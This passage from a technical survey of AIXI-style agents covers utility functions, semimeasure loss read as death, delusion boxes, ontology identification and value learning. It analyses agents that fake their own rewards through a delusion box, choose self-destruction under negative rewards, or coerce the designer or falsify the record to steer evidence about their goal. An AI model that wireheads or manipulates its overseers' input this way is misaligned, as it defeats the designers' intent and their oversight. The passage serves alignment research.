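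Experience doesn't help, because some of these environments reproduce the agent's history exactly up to now and then start giving high utility. A steeper prior doesn't help either, because $B(n)$ grows faster than the prior's weights shrink, as long as every computable environment keeps some weight and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that weight.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* accepts unbounded utilities as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. That may work for other agents, but under AIXI's prior such events are never unlikely enough. De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the problem, including a smaller set of hypotheses, an uncomputable utility function, or one that depends on something other than percepts. The simplest is to bound the utility. Standard AIXI already does this, since it sums bounded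 rewards over a finite lifetime or with discounting.

A ceiling on the score changes the goal, though. Suppose the designer scores $n$ diamonds as $n/(n+1000)$, which never reaches 1. Then 1,000 diamonds score 0.5 and 9,000 score 0.9. The agent prefers a guaranteed 1,000 diamonds to a 40% chance of any number, because the gamble's expected score is below 0.4. AIXI cannot have the goal "as many diamonds as possible on average", and the designer's choice of 1,000 in the formula determines how much risk the agent will take.

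### When waiting always pays

A bounded utility function can still leave the agent without a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent can claim a single reward at any time. Claiming at step $t$ gives utility $1 - 1/t$, which is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, and never claiming gives 0. Like Hutter's worker with no last day, the agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

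The function fails because it isn't continuous. Take the history in which the agent waits forever, and look at only its first $n$ steps. Among the histories that begin this way, the best are worth almost 1 and the worst are worth 0, and this gap stays the same however large $n$ is. For a continuous utility function, the gap shrinks to zero along every infinite history:

$$u(\omega) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega' \text{ begins with } \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega' \text{ begins with } \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega').$$

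Here $\omega$ is an infinite history, $\omega_{1:n}$ is its first $n$ steps, and inf and sup are the lowest and highest utilities that the continuations reach or approach. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists whenever $u$ is continuous. Discounting would give their example an optimal policy. If each step of delay multiplies the payment by 0.9, the best choice is to claim at step 4, which is worth $0.9^4 \times 0.75 \approx 0.49$.

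The condition excludes goals about how things turn out in the long run, such as "From some day onwards, the vault always holds a diamond". Any finite history could continue in a way that meets this goal or in a way that doesn't. The designer has to add dates or discounting to such a goal, which means deciding how much an earlier success is worth compared with a later one.

If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, a continuous utility function is bounded. If utilities had no upper bound, they would also have none among the histories that start with some particular first step, then among those that continue with some particular second step, and so on. Together these steps form an infinite history with a finite utility, but histories arbitrarily close to it would have arbitrarily large utilities, which contradicts continuity.

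### What a history that stops is worth

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that print some percepts and then no more. The designer therefore has to decide what an unfinished history is worth, even with a goal that makes no mention of endings. In an environment $\nu$, the probability that no percept follows history $h$ and action $a$ is the semimeasure loss,

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha).$$

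Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the lost probability as the chance that the agent dies. An agent chooses its actions in response to percepts, so without another percept it never acts again. They prove that an agent that maximises reward behaves exactly as if the lost probability led to a state that gives reward 0 forever. Nobody has to specify that 0, because it follows from adding up only the rewards that arrive.

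Wyeth and Hutter offer another reading, in which the program has merely stopped making predictions. The history will go on, but the program gives no information about how. On this reading a semimeasure stands for a whole set of probability distributions, each of which spreads the missing probability differently over the possible continuations. To get a single number out of the set, they use the Choquet integral, a kind of average from the theory of imprecise probability. For the semimeasures in question, it equals the expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set:

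$$\oint u\, d\nu = \min_{p}\, \mathbb{E}_p[u].$$

It is as if an opponent could place the missing probability on any continuation of the unfinished history, and always chose the worst.

The choice of interpretation can reverse a decision. In the environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability one half the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

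An agent that always takes action 1 collects $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its payment at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. If stopping is death, its policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3},$$

so the safe policy wins.

Now treat the stop as ignorance. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. The history breaks off at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and the steps from $t$ onwards have a total weight of $2^{-(t-1)}$. The worst continuations therefore add

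$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-(t-1)} = \frac{2}{3},$$

which brings the risky policy to 4/3. Averaging over complete histories gives the same answer. One that breaks off at the first step is worth 1, at the second 1.5, at the third 1.75, and the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for an average of 4/3. The agent now takes the risk.

Solomonoff proposed a third treatment, normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the remaining predictions so that they add up to 1. With normalisation, action 2 carries no risk.

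| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death: nothing more to collect | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance: the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation: no chance of stopping | 1 | 2 |

More generally, if we assign an unfinished history a reward of $c$ per step, the risky policy is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(1+c)$ and is better when $c > \tfrac{1}{2}$.

The worst-case figure depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the designer adds 0 to the list, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 per step, and the risky policy's figure drops back to 2/3, even though the environment behaves as before. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death and worst-case readings always agree when rewards are non-negative and 0 is among them, so a designer who sets up rewards this way doesn't have to choose between the two.

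Otherwise, the death reading is hard to defend. In the blog post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth points out that histories tend to stop after simple beginnings, many of which have nothing to do with destruction. AIXI could also expect its body to be destroyed but its percepts to continue, perhaps as an endless run of black images.

Wyeth is not convinced by the worst-case reading either, and sees no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic about what one doesn't know. A commenter replies that an agent can't steer what it can't predict, so the outcomes it can't predict will probably be worse than the ones it steers. This supports some caution, but hardly the assumption that the worst always happens. Normalisation also has an advantage, because the normalised prior can learn to predict selected symbols of a partly adversarial sequence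 where the original prior fails. The worst-case reading has computational advantages, but they don't bear on which reading fits the designer's wishes.

A designer could instead assign utilities to unfinished histories, say with a penalty for stopping. Continuity restricts this too, because it requires the penalty to shrink toward zero the later the history stops. If the penalty were fixed, a history that matched an endless one for longer and longer before stopping would never get closer to it in value.

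### Agents that prefer to stop

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. It can change a great deal when a semimeasure's missing probability is read as the chance of death, because the reward for death stays at 0 while the other rewards shift.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1, and can end its history at any time by jumping off a cliff. Jumping is worth 0, so the agent doesn't jump. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the agent receives −0.1 per step, which is still close to the maximum, but jumping is still worth 0 and is now its best action. Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain death, an agent that knows its environment takes that action. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever it could get some reward by living. The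 designer can prevent the reversal by adding an explicit death state with its own reward. The worst-case reading doesn't have this problem, because subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the worst continuation by the same amount.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is from a biased sample. If one world carries a half chance of death at each step, and a safe twin produces the same percepts but never kills the agent, every step the agent survives doubles the odds in favour of the twin. After ten steps the odds have grown 1,024-fold. Only the agent's death would be evidence against the twin, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, along the path it actually takes, tends to zero even when the true risk doesn't. But an agent that has always stayed away from a cliff may go on believing that jumping would kill it.

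Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. The agent would want to stop, so it would destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it could become more dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that a relatively safe way for it to end itself is hard to design. Their theorem about AIXI's beliefs implies that an agent that tries to die and survives will grow more confident that such attempts don't work. It may then look for more drastic ones.

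### The delusion box

A utility function can meet all of these conditions and still be a poor goal. In a post about the 2025 paper *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that a safe and useful utility function is easy to write down and says the paper doesn't address that problem directly. Ring and Orseau had already found a serious obstacle to writing one.

Ring and Orseau place a delusion box between the world and the agent. Every observation passes through the box, and the agent may supply a program as part of each action for the box to run on the observations. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged. It represents any way a real agent might alter its own inputs, such as holding a picture in front of its camera. They then ask which of four agents would use the box.

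The reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of the observation, so it programs the box to replace that part with a constant 1. It leaves the rest of the observation unchanged and can still see the world. If it would earn $\bar r$ per step without the box, it does this once its probability that the box exists passes $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds when $\bar r = 0.5$.

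The goal seeker gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that utility. The box can produce the required observations directly. If one picture of a diamond is enough and making a real diamond takes ten steps, the box has the higher expected utility once its probability exceeds $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%.

The prediction seeker scores a point each time it predicts its next observation correctly. It has the box output a monotonous sequence, which it then always predicts correctly. Both it and the goal seeker stop observing the world, because they have to replace their real observations with the box's output.

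The knowledge seeker gains nothing by this. It already knows what its own program will print, and every environment that contains a box would produce the same output, so the output can't rule any of them out. Only observations from the outside world can rule out environments. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can fake a reward but not new knowledge. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but wasn't sure.

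Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but don't present them as theorems. They claim that a knowledge seeker that already knows its environment "will not consistently use" the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box must not be able to generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box that could do so would be like the detuned television, and the 2011 knowledge seeker might keep watching it. The 2013 agent should not, because noise doesn't change its weights.

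The diamond counter behaves like the goal seeker because its utility function is computed from camera images, and the box can supply better images of diamonds than any factory can. Replacing the reward with this utility function makes the problem worse in one respect. Cohen's agent had to experiment to learn that its reward depended on what the camera recorded, whereas the diamond counter's utility is defined that way from the start.

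Histories also contain actions, so the designer could assign a score of 0 to any history in which the agent reprograms the box. That works in Ring and Orseau's model, where the box's program is a labelled part of each action. It is much harder in a world where the agent might print a photograph and tape it to the camera lens, using the same movements it needs for its intended work. The function would have to detect every such sequence from the agent's own records, which the agent can falsify once one trick has succeeded.

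Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent is little help to a designer who wants diamonds, because it has no reason to prefer a world with more of them and might destroy one to learn from the result. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also objects that knowledge seeking is too specialised, and looks for an approach that would suit many human-designed goals by making utility depend on the agent's model of the world. De Blanc had already questioned defining utility on perceptions at all, comparing it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves.

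## Giving the goal as a fact about the outside world

A designer who wants diamonds rather than pictures of them would want the agent's utility to depend on how much diamond the world contains. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, poses the test of describing an agent with unlimited computing power that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The article measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

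AIXI has no obvious place to put that definition. Its hypotheses are programs, which only have to print the right percepts when given the actions. We can interpret a program's output because it has to match the bits from the webcam, but we don't know what the rest of the program's memory means. Even if a program contains an atom-by-atom model of the world, nothing in it marks which bits represent carbon.

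Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside an agent's model of the world, the things its goal is about. Arbital gives two ways it can arise. If the goal is about diamonds, for example, we may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since carbon nuclei contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something else. Or we may know the physics perfectly but not how the agent's model represents it.

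### Undecidable and undefined

Part of the difficulty comes from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Suppose a property of programs depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have the property while others lack it. Then no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

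"Prints a picture of a diamond at some point" is a property of this kind. Suppose an algorithm could always detect it. For any program $p$, we could build a new program that runs $p$ silently and prints a picture of a diamond if $p$ finishes. Applying the algorithm to the new program would determine whether $p$ finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. Much the same construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

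This would stop a real machine, but it matters less for AIXI, which is uncomputable anyway. A question can have a definite answer that no algorithm can find, and a utility function built on such answers is still well defined.

A program's outputs may not show whether the world it simulates contains a diamond. For example, three programs could model the images from a camera pointed into a sealed vault. One simulates a vault with a diamond in it and calculates the image from the light the diamond reflects. Another simulates a vault with a glass copy that nothing the agent can do will expose. The third generates the images without simulating a vault. If all three produce the same percepts for every sequence of actions, no test of their outputs can distinguish them, however much computing power it uses. The agent's experience can't distinguish them either, so their relative weights never change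 from those in the prior.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply here, because containing a diamond isn't a property of a program's outputs. A test could inspect the program's text instead, and many such tests are easy, such as checking whether the program is longer than 1,000 bits. But nobody has specified a test of the text that finds diamonds. Under a sufficiently complicated decoding rule, almost any long computation could count as containing diamonds, so the designer would also have to specify which decodings are legitimate.

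*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) connects this to a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised, which is that models with exactly the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. Arbital gives an extreme case, a program that predicts well because it simulates another universe whose inhabitants do the predicting. To count our diamonds, a utility function would have to find those inhabitants and decode their thoughts, and even this would work only if they had kept a count.

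### Scoring programs instead of histories

The LessWrong post *Universal agents and utility functions* replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function on complete histories of actions and observations. Such a function still can't distinguish diamonds from pictures of diamonds that look the same to the agent. Alex Mennen's reply, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, instead defines utility on pairs of a program and a sequence of actions. If the world runs on a program, that program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never sees.

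AIXI's equation needs only a small change. All the programs that fit a given history print the same rewards, so we can move the sum of rewards inside the sum over programs and then put the new utility $u$ in its place:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\ \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1\ldots o_m} u(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\;2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Suppose the agent can either run a process that makes a diamond 70% of the time or tape a photograph of one over its lens. If the utility function $u$ scores camera images, the process has an expected score of 0.7 and the photograph scores 1. If $u$ instead scores whether the programs that model the environment contain a diamond, the photograph scores 0 and the agent runs the process.

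Perhaps surprisingly, the new agent does nothing that a utility function on histories couldn't have made it do. A discussion under Mennen's post works this out. Score each history by the average of $u$ over the programs that fit it, weighted by their prior weights,

$$u'(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h} u(q,a)\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h} 2^{-\ell(q)}},$$

and an agent that maximises $u'$ makes the same choices. So what changes is how the designer can express the goal. Nobody would think of writing down $u'$ directly, since it has the whole universal prior inside it, whereas "count the diamonds in $q$" at least sounds like something one could write.

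Mennen says that $u$ only has to compute everything that happens when the agent acts in a given program and rate how desirable that is. For a program with no labels, this is still the problem we started with. The earlier poster objected that the proposal solves wireheading only if we can specify which environments contain delusion boxes and the like.

Even a perfect diamond detector would not be enough if the real world is too complicated for any of the agent's programs to reproduce exactly. The agent would then have to rely on approximations, and it would keep the ones that predict its percepts. Such a program can accurately predict what a webcam shows and still be badly wrong about the diamonds on the far side of the Moon.

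### A universe made only of atoms

The programs would be easy to read if they were all written in the same terms. In an example from Arbital, a designer who knows about atoms but not nuclei builds an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms. Every simulation represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function measures the amount of diamond by counting type-6 objects bound to exactly four others.

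In the thought experiment, the designer has every other advantage. The agent runs on an indestructible computer, already knows how simulated light hitting its webcam turns into data, and uses a version of atomic physics adjusted to fit everything the programmers have observed. These assumptions set aside the problem of the agent's own place in the world model.

Now the agent does experiments in our universe, which is not made of classical atoms. A person who wanted diamonds would accept the results and decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. AIXI-atomic can't do this because it has no hypotheses about nuclei. Its simplest hypothesis that fits the data is that a gigantic computer, built out of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains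 this computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect our carbon to end up as diamond.

Another way to describe the failure is that the agent cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms. A hypothesis affects a choice only through its probability times the difference in utility between the actions. That product is zero whether the agent gives quark universes no probability or gives them some probability but assigns the same utility to everything that happens in them.

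We know about quantum fields, so we wouldn't make this particular mistake. But physicists have had quantum field theory for only about a century, and a new theory may replace it. A practical agent would probably face the same problem much sooner. It might represent an aeroplane in terms of wings when working on aerodynamics and in terms of atoms when working on chemistry. Even finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds could break a utility function that relied on the old representation.

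### Finding the goal in a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions*, by Bill Hibbard, proposes defining the goal in terms of a model the agent has already learned. The designer supplies a specification, which could be a verbal description, images or a table of numbers. Once the agent has learned its model, a matching algorithm looks for the part that fits the specification, and the utility function depends on that part.

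Hibbard's agent keeps a single model, the program $q_0$ that best explains its history $h$. This program may involve chance, so the same history can go with several sequences $z$ of hidden states. The utility of the history is the average over them:

$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Hibbard works through an example world with three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the old value of $s$, and $v$ takes the old value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was true, except that the result is flipped one time in a hundred. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. It also has a switch that replaces what it sees with values it chooses, which serves as a delusion box. Its specification assigns a score of 1 whenever one of its actions equals "the environment variable that is not observed".

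The agent can infer that such a variable exists because its observations usually repeat in a seven-step cycle, and two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track the cycle. Hibbard argues that with enough training the agent will very probably learn the correct rules, and proves that an agent with the correct model never uses the switch.

This is because using it would make the agent worse at guessing $r$, and pleasant images don't raise the score. While the agent watches, it knows $r$ for certain, because $r$ is the $s$ it saw one step ago. If it blinds itself, it misses the occasional random flips, and these accumulate. Under Hibbard's rules, its guesses are right about 96% of the time after seven unseen updates and 72% after seventy, and eventually they are no better than a coin toss.

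This gives the agent a reason to observe the world. Of the observation-based goals, only seeking knowledge did this. The argument depends on the noise, though, because in a deterministic world an agent that has learned the rules and knows the current state can predict everything. Hibbard concedes that its utility function then places no extra value on observing. Hibbard also gives examples instead of a general proof, and assumes that a matching algorithm exists, although for "diamond" the matching is most of the problem. Even the simpler description "the variable that is not observed" would fail in a world with two hidden variables, or none.

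In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways than wireheading, much as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

When the agent replaces its model, it has to match the goal to the new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks whether a fixed procedure could do this. A programmer would write a utility function for one model that people understand, and the procedure would translate it into every other model, ideally before the agent is switched on.

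De Blanc's method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The actions and observations are the same in the old model, $O_0$, and the new one, $O_1$, because the agent's body stays the same when its model of the world changes.

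The translation is a matrix $\phi$ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability distribution over states of the old one. If $u_0$ is the old utility function, the new one is

$$u_1(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,u_0(i),$$

so a new state is worth the average of the old states it might correspond to.

The remaining task is to choose $\phi$. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the models and not on what anyone has named the states. If the two models are the same apart from the names, $\phi$ should simply match them up, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. The method therefore looks for $\phi$ together with a map $\psi$ in the other direction, such that each model can stand in for the other. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply $x$ there and translate the result back.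 Both models should also predict the same observations. The best pair of maps minimises the total error

$$\sum_x D\bigl(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi\bigr)+D\bigl(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\bigr)+\sum_x D\bigl(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi\bigr)+D\bigl(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi\bigr),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero when they are equal. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each observation term that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

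For example, suppose an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran a simple search for $\phi$ ten times from random starting points. In the best result, the ends of the new corridor match the ends of the old one, and the positions next to them match their old counterparts. The new middle position is split about evenly between the two old middle ones, with weights of 0.503 on the second position and 0.496 on the third. The old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still heads for the right end, as intended.

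The same matrix works for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, its utilities would become (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), and it would go to the fourth of five. It would still be one step from the right end, although "third from the left" described the old goal equally well. The structure of the two models determines which description carries over, without input from the designer.

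That is a problem when the new model makes distinctions the old one lacked. An agent that discovers neutrons learns that some carbon atoms have two more than usual. Arbital asks whether a diamond made of this carbon-14 should count, and compares this to asking whether our concern for people should extend to chimpanzees once we know how similar their brains are to ours. Knowing more about the atoms or the brains doesn't settle what we want. A map like de Blanc's would classify the diamond by how similarly the two kinds of carbon behave. It would presumably also count a fake diamond that looks and behaves like a real one in every respect the old model covers.

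De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intends it as a starting point. It takes too much computation for large models, and the search can get stuck on poor solutions. It doesn't cover continuous models, steps of different lengths or an agent that gets new sensors. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, many of which have no finite set of states, so the method in its current form can't give AIXI a goal. De Blanc suggests studying how people keep their values when their picture of the world changes.

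### Hypotheses with readable parts

AIXI-atomic failed because its hypotheses were too narrow, while AIXI's are too varied to read. Arbital proposes a "transparent" prior as a compromise. Its hypotheses could still explain any computable sequence of percepts, but they would all be written in a language that describes the world as objects, causes and categories. The hope is that the simplest good explanation of our world in such a language would already have a category for diamond that the designer knows how to find.

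One candidate language is the dynamic Bayesian network, which describes the world as a set of variables that influence one another from one step to the next. Hibbard's small world was of this kind. In such a network, the designer can meaningfully ask for "the cause of these pictures of diamonds". The designer could also search for things that fit a description, such as being made of six parts of each of three kinds and bound to four others like it in a tetrahedron. The designer could repeat the search whenever the model changed.

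However, a picture has many causes, including the stone, the light and the lens, and the designer has to specify which one is meant. The problem with AIXI-atomic can also recur, because the most natural network for our world might simulate some other program, and the diamonds would again be hard to find inside it. The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would first have to find the programmers in its model, which is the same kind of problem.

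No theorem supports any of this. Arbital suggests starting with a toy problem in which an agent learns a simple network and pursues a goal about the cause of the cause of what it senses.

### Concepts that two models must share

The designer and the agent may describe the world differently and still share some concepts. Natural latents are an attempt to identify the concepts they must share. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observables with hidden variables, or latents, which may be completely different from the other's. The only requirement is that each agent's latents account for the whole connection between the observables, so that once we know those latents, learning $X_1$ doesn't help us predict $X_2$.

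Alice's latent is natural if it meets this requirement and can also be worked out from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. The temperature of a gas is a rough example. We can find it by measuring either of two distant regions, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other.

The main theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latents Bob uses, exactly when hers is natural. If her latent is natural, it is something $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, and Bob's latent must capture everything they have in common. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so Alice has this guarantee only if each observable alone determines her latent.

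The result still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated, which matters because they rarely hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the underlying theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree, and knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit for an unknown fair toss.

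What a stone is made of may be approximately a natural latent, since a chip from either end reveals it. That would help the designer, but the theorem has three limitations. First, many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Two coins that agree 75% of the time are correlated, but they have no exact natural latent because neither coin determines anything about the other with certainty. Second, a natural latent has to show in each of the observables, so the theorem doesn't help with a perfect glass copy in the vault if the observables are the agent's camera images. Third, the theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. The entire memory of one of AIXI's programs could serve as Bob's latent if it determined both observables, and "diamond" would then be some function of that memory, possibly an extremely complicated one. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have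 to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

### Goals about which computations the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, avoid translating between physical models. They consider and reject a map like de Blanc's, from the agent's physics to the terms of its goal. They worry that a hypothesis containing such a map can easily tie the laws of physics to the goal. "If all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles" would be only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, and an agent that cares about paperclips would have to take it seriously.

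Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines the goal over computations. Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, so one can be about atoms and another about quantum fields. Each hypothesis also includes beliefs about how those states relate to the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the physical universe is running. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because the agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set.

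In the simplest case, there is one program that outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The lamp then carries information about the output, which suggests that something in the universe is computing it. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest probability the agent can give to the program not running is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions, here $1-0.7=0.3$. If the lamp were equally likely to be lit for either output, this maximum would be 1, and the program might not be running.

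To give an agent the goal of making diamonds, the designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning and writes a program that simulates it. The theory doesn't have to be true. A course of events in that theory counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it, and the agent tries to make a course of events with many diamonds real. When the agent discovers quarks, the physical states in its model of the world change, but the domain of its goal stays the same.

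Kosoy, replying to a question about the post, says the framework solves ontology identification by asserting that computations are the correct ontology. A designer who wants diamonds they can hold might not agree, because a computer that simulates a diamond in enough detail seems to have made one under this definition.

A stranger restriction is that the agent's goal can only treat the running of more computations as an improvement or as making no difference. This is because the bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the world might reveal it. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle. It means that no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything. A diamond maximiser's goal can satisfy the principle, but the goal of preventing suffering can't, and Kosoy and Appel admit that human preferences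 seem to violate it. A later post, *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, presents new definitions that remove the requirement.

The proofs in the 2021 work concern the bridge transform on finite sets and show that the theory agrees with the ordinary one when the agent is separate from its environment. Kosoy and Appel had no guarantee that such an agent learns well and no universal prior for it. They also didn't know how to define the diamond goal when the chosen physics involves chance. About a year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems but no new faults in the framework.

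### Asking the model instead of reading it

The designer could also train a second system to answer questions about what the agent's model represents. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge", and their main example is again a diamond in a vault. People train the second system on cases where they can check whether the diamond is there. The system might learn to report what the model represents, or what a person watching the camera would believe. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers in every case people can check, but they give different answers when a thief puts a convincing picture in front of the camera. The choice between them is underdetermined in the same way as the choice between the programs with the diamond and the glass copy. The researchers found counterexamples to the training methods they considered and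 did not prove a general solution.

Paul Christiano, who worked on that problem, doubts that ontology identification is the right way to describe the difficulty. In comments on Arbital's article, he argues that the difficulty arises because the diamond example tempts designers to specify a model of the world by hand and then say which part of it is diamond. To him, that seems a dead end for realistic goals, and almost as clearly for diamonds. An agent that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same ability to work out what it refers to under a new theory of physics. Christiano still thinks getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but he finds this a strange way to attack it.

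## Letting the agent learn the goal from evidence

A designer who can't define the goal could leave the agent uncertain about it and let the agent learn it from experience. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) calls such agents value learners. They can learn and maximise any utility function, as long as someone gives them an idea of what counts as evidence about it.

### A pool of goals

The designer supplies a pool of utility functions and a rule, $P(u\mid h)$, for how probable each of them is given a history $h$. In cycle $k$, the agent takes the action

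$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h),$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $h$ runs over the complete histories that could follow. As the LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would give the utility functions in that future, which may differ from the ones it gives them now.

This makes information about the goal worth having. Suppose the designer wants either industrial diamond grit or gemstones, and the agent thinks each is equally likely. Making grit has a utility of 1.0 if the designer wants grit, making gemstones has a utility of 0.4 if the designer wants gemstones, and making the wrong product has a utility of 0. If the agent makes grit without asking, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks first and gets an honest answer, it can make the right product, and its expected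 utility is $\tfrac12\times 1.0+\tfrac12\times 0.4=0.7$. The agent therefore asks, even though nobody programmed it to.

The designer still has to write the rule $P(u\mid h)$, which is now the hard part. AIXI can correct many of its beliefs about the world because wrong programs mispredict percepts. A utility function predicts nothing until the designer specifies how percepts depend on it, so experience can't correct a bad rule. Potapov and Rodionov complain that Dewey presents only a general framework, with no technical details of how to make such an agent safe.

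The inner sum depends only on $h$, so a value learner acts exactly like an agent with the single utility function $u'(h)=\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$. Any problem that can arise with a utility function on histories can therefore arise here too, including the delusion box.

### Steering the evidence

Suppose the agent can also force the answer, by threatening the designer or by typing "grit" into the record itself. If $P(u\mid h)$ treats every recorded answer as proof, forcing "grit" gives the agent an expected utility of 1.0, more than the 0.7 it gets from asking honestly. If a forced answer is not treated as evidence, both goals still have probability one half, so making grit is worth only 0.5 and the agent asks honestly instead.

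*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) shows when certain agents have this motive and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the general conditions. Its reward functions score complete histories, so they are utility functions in the sense used here.

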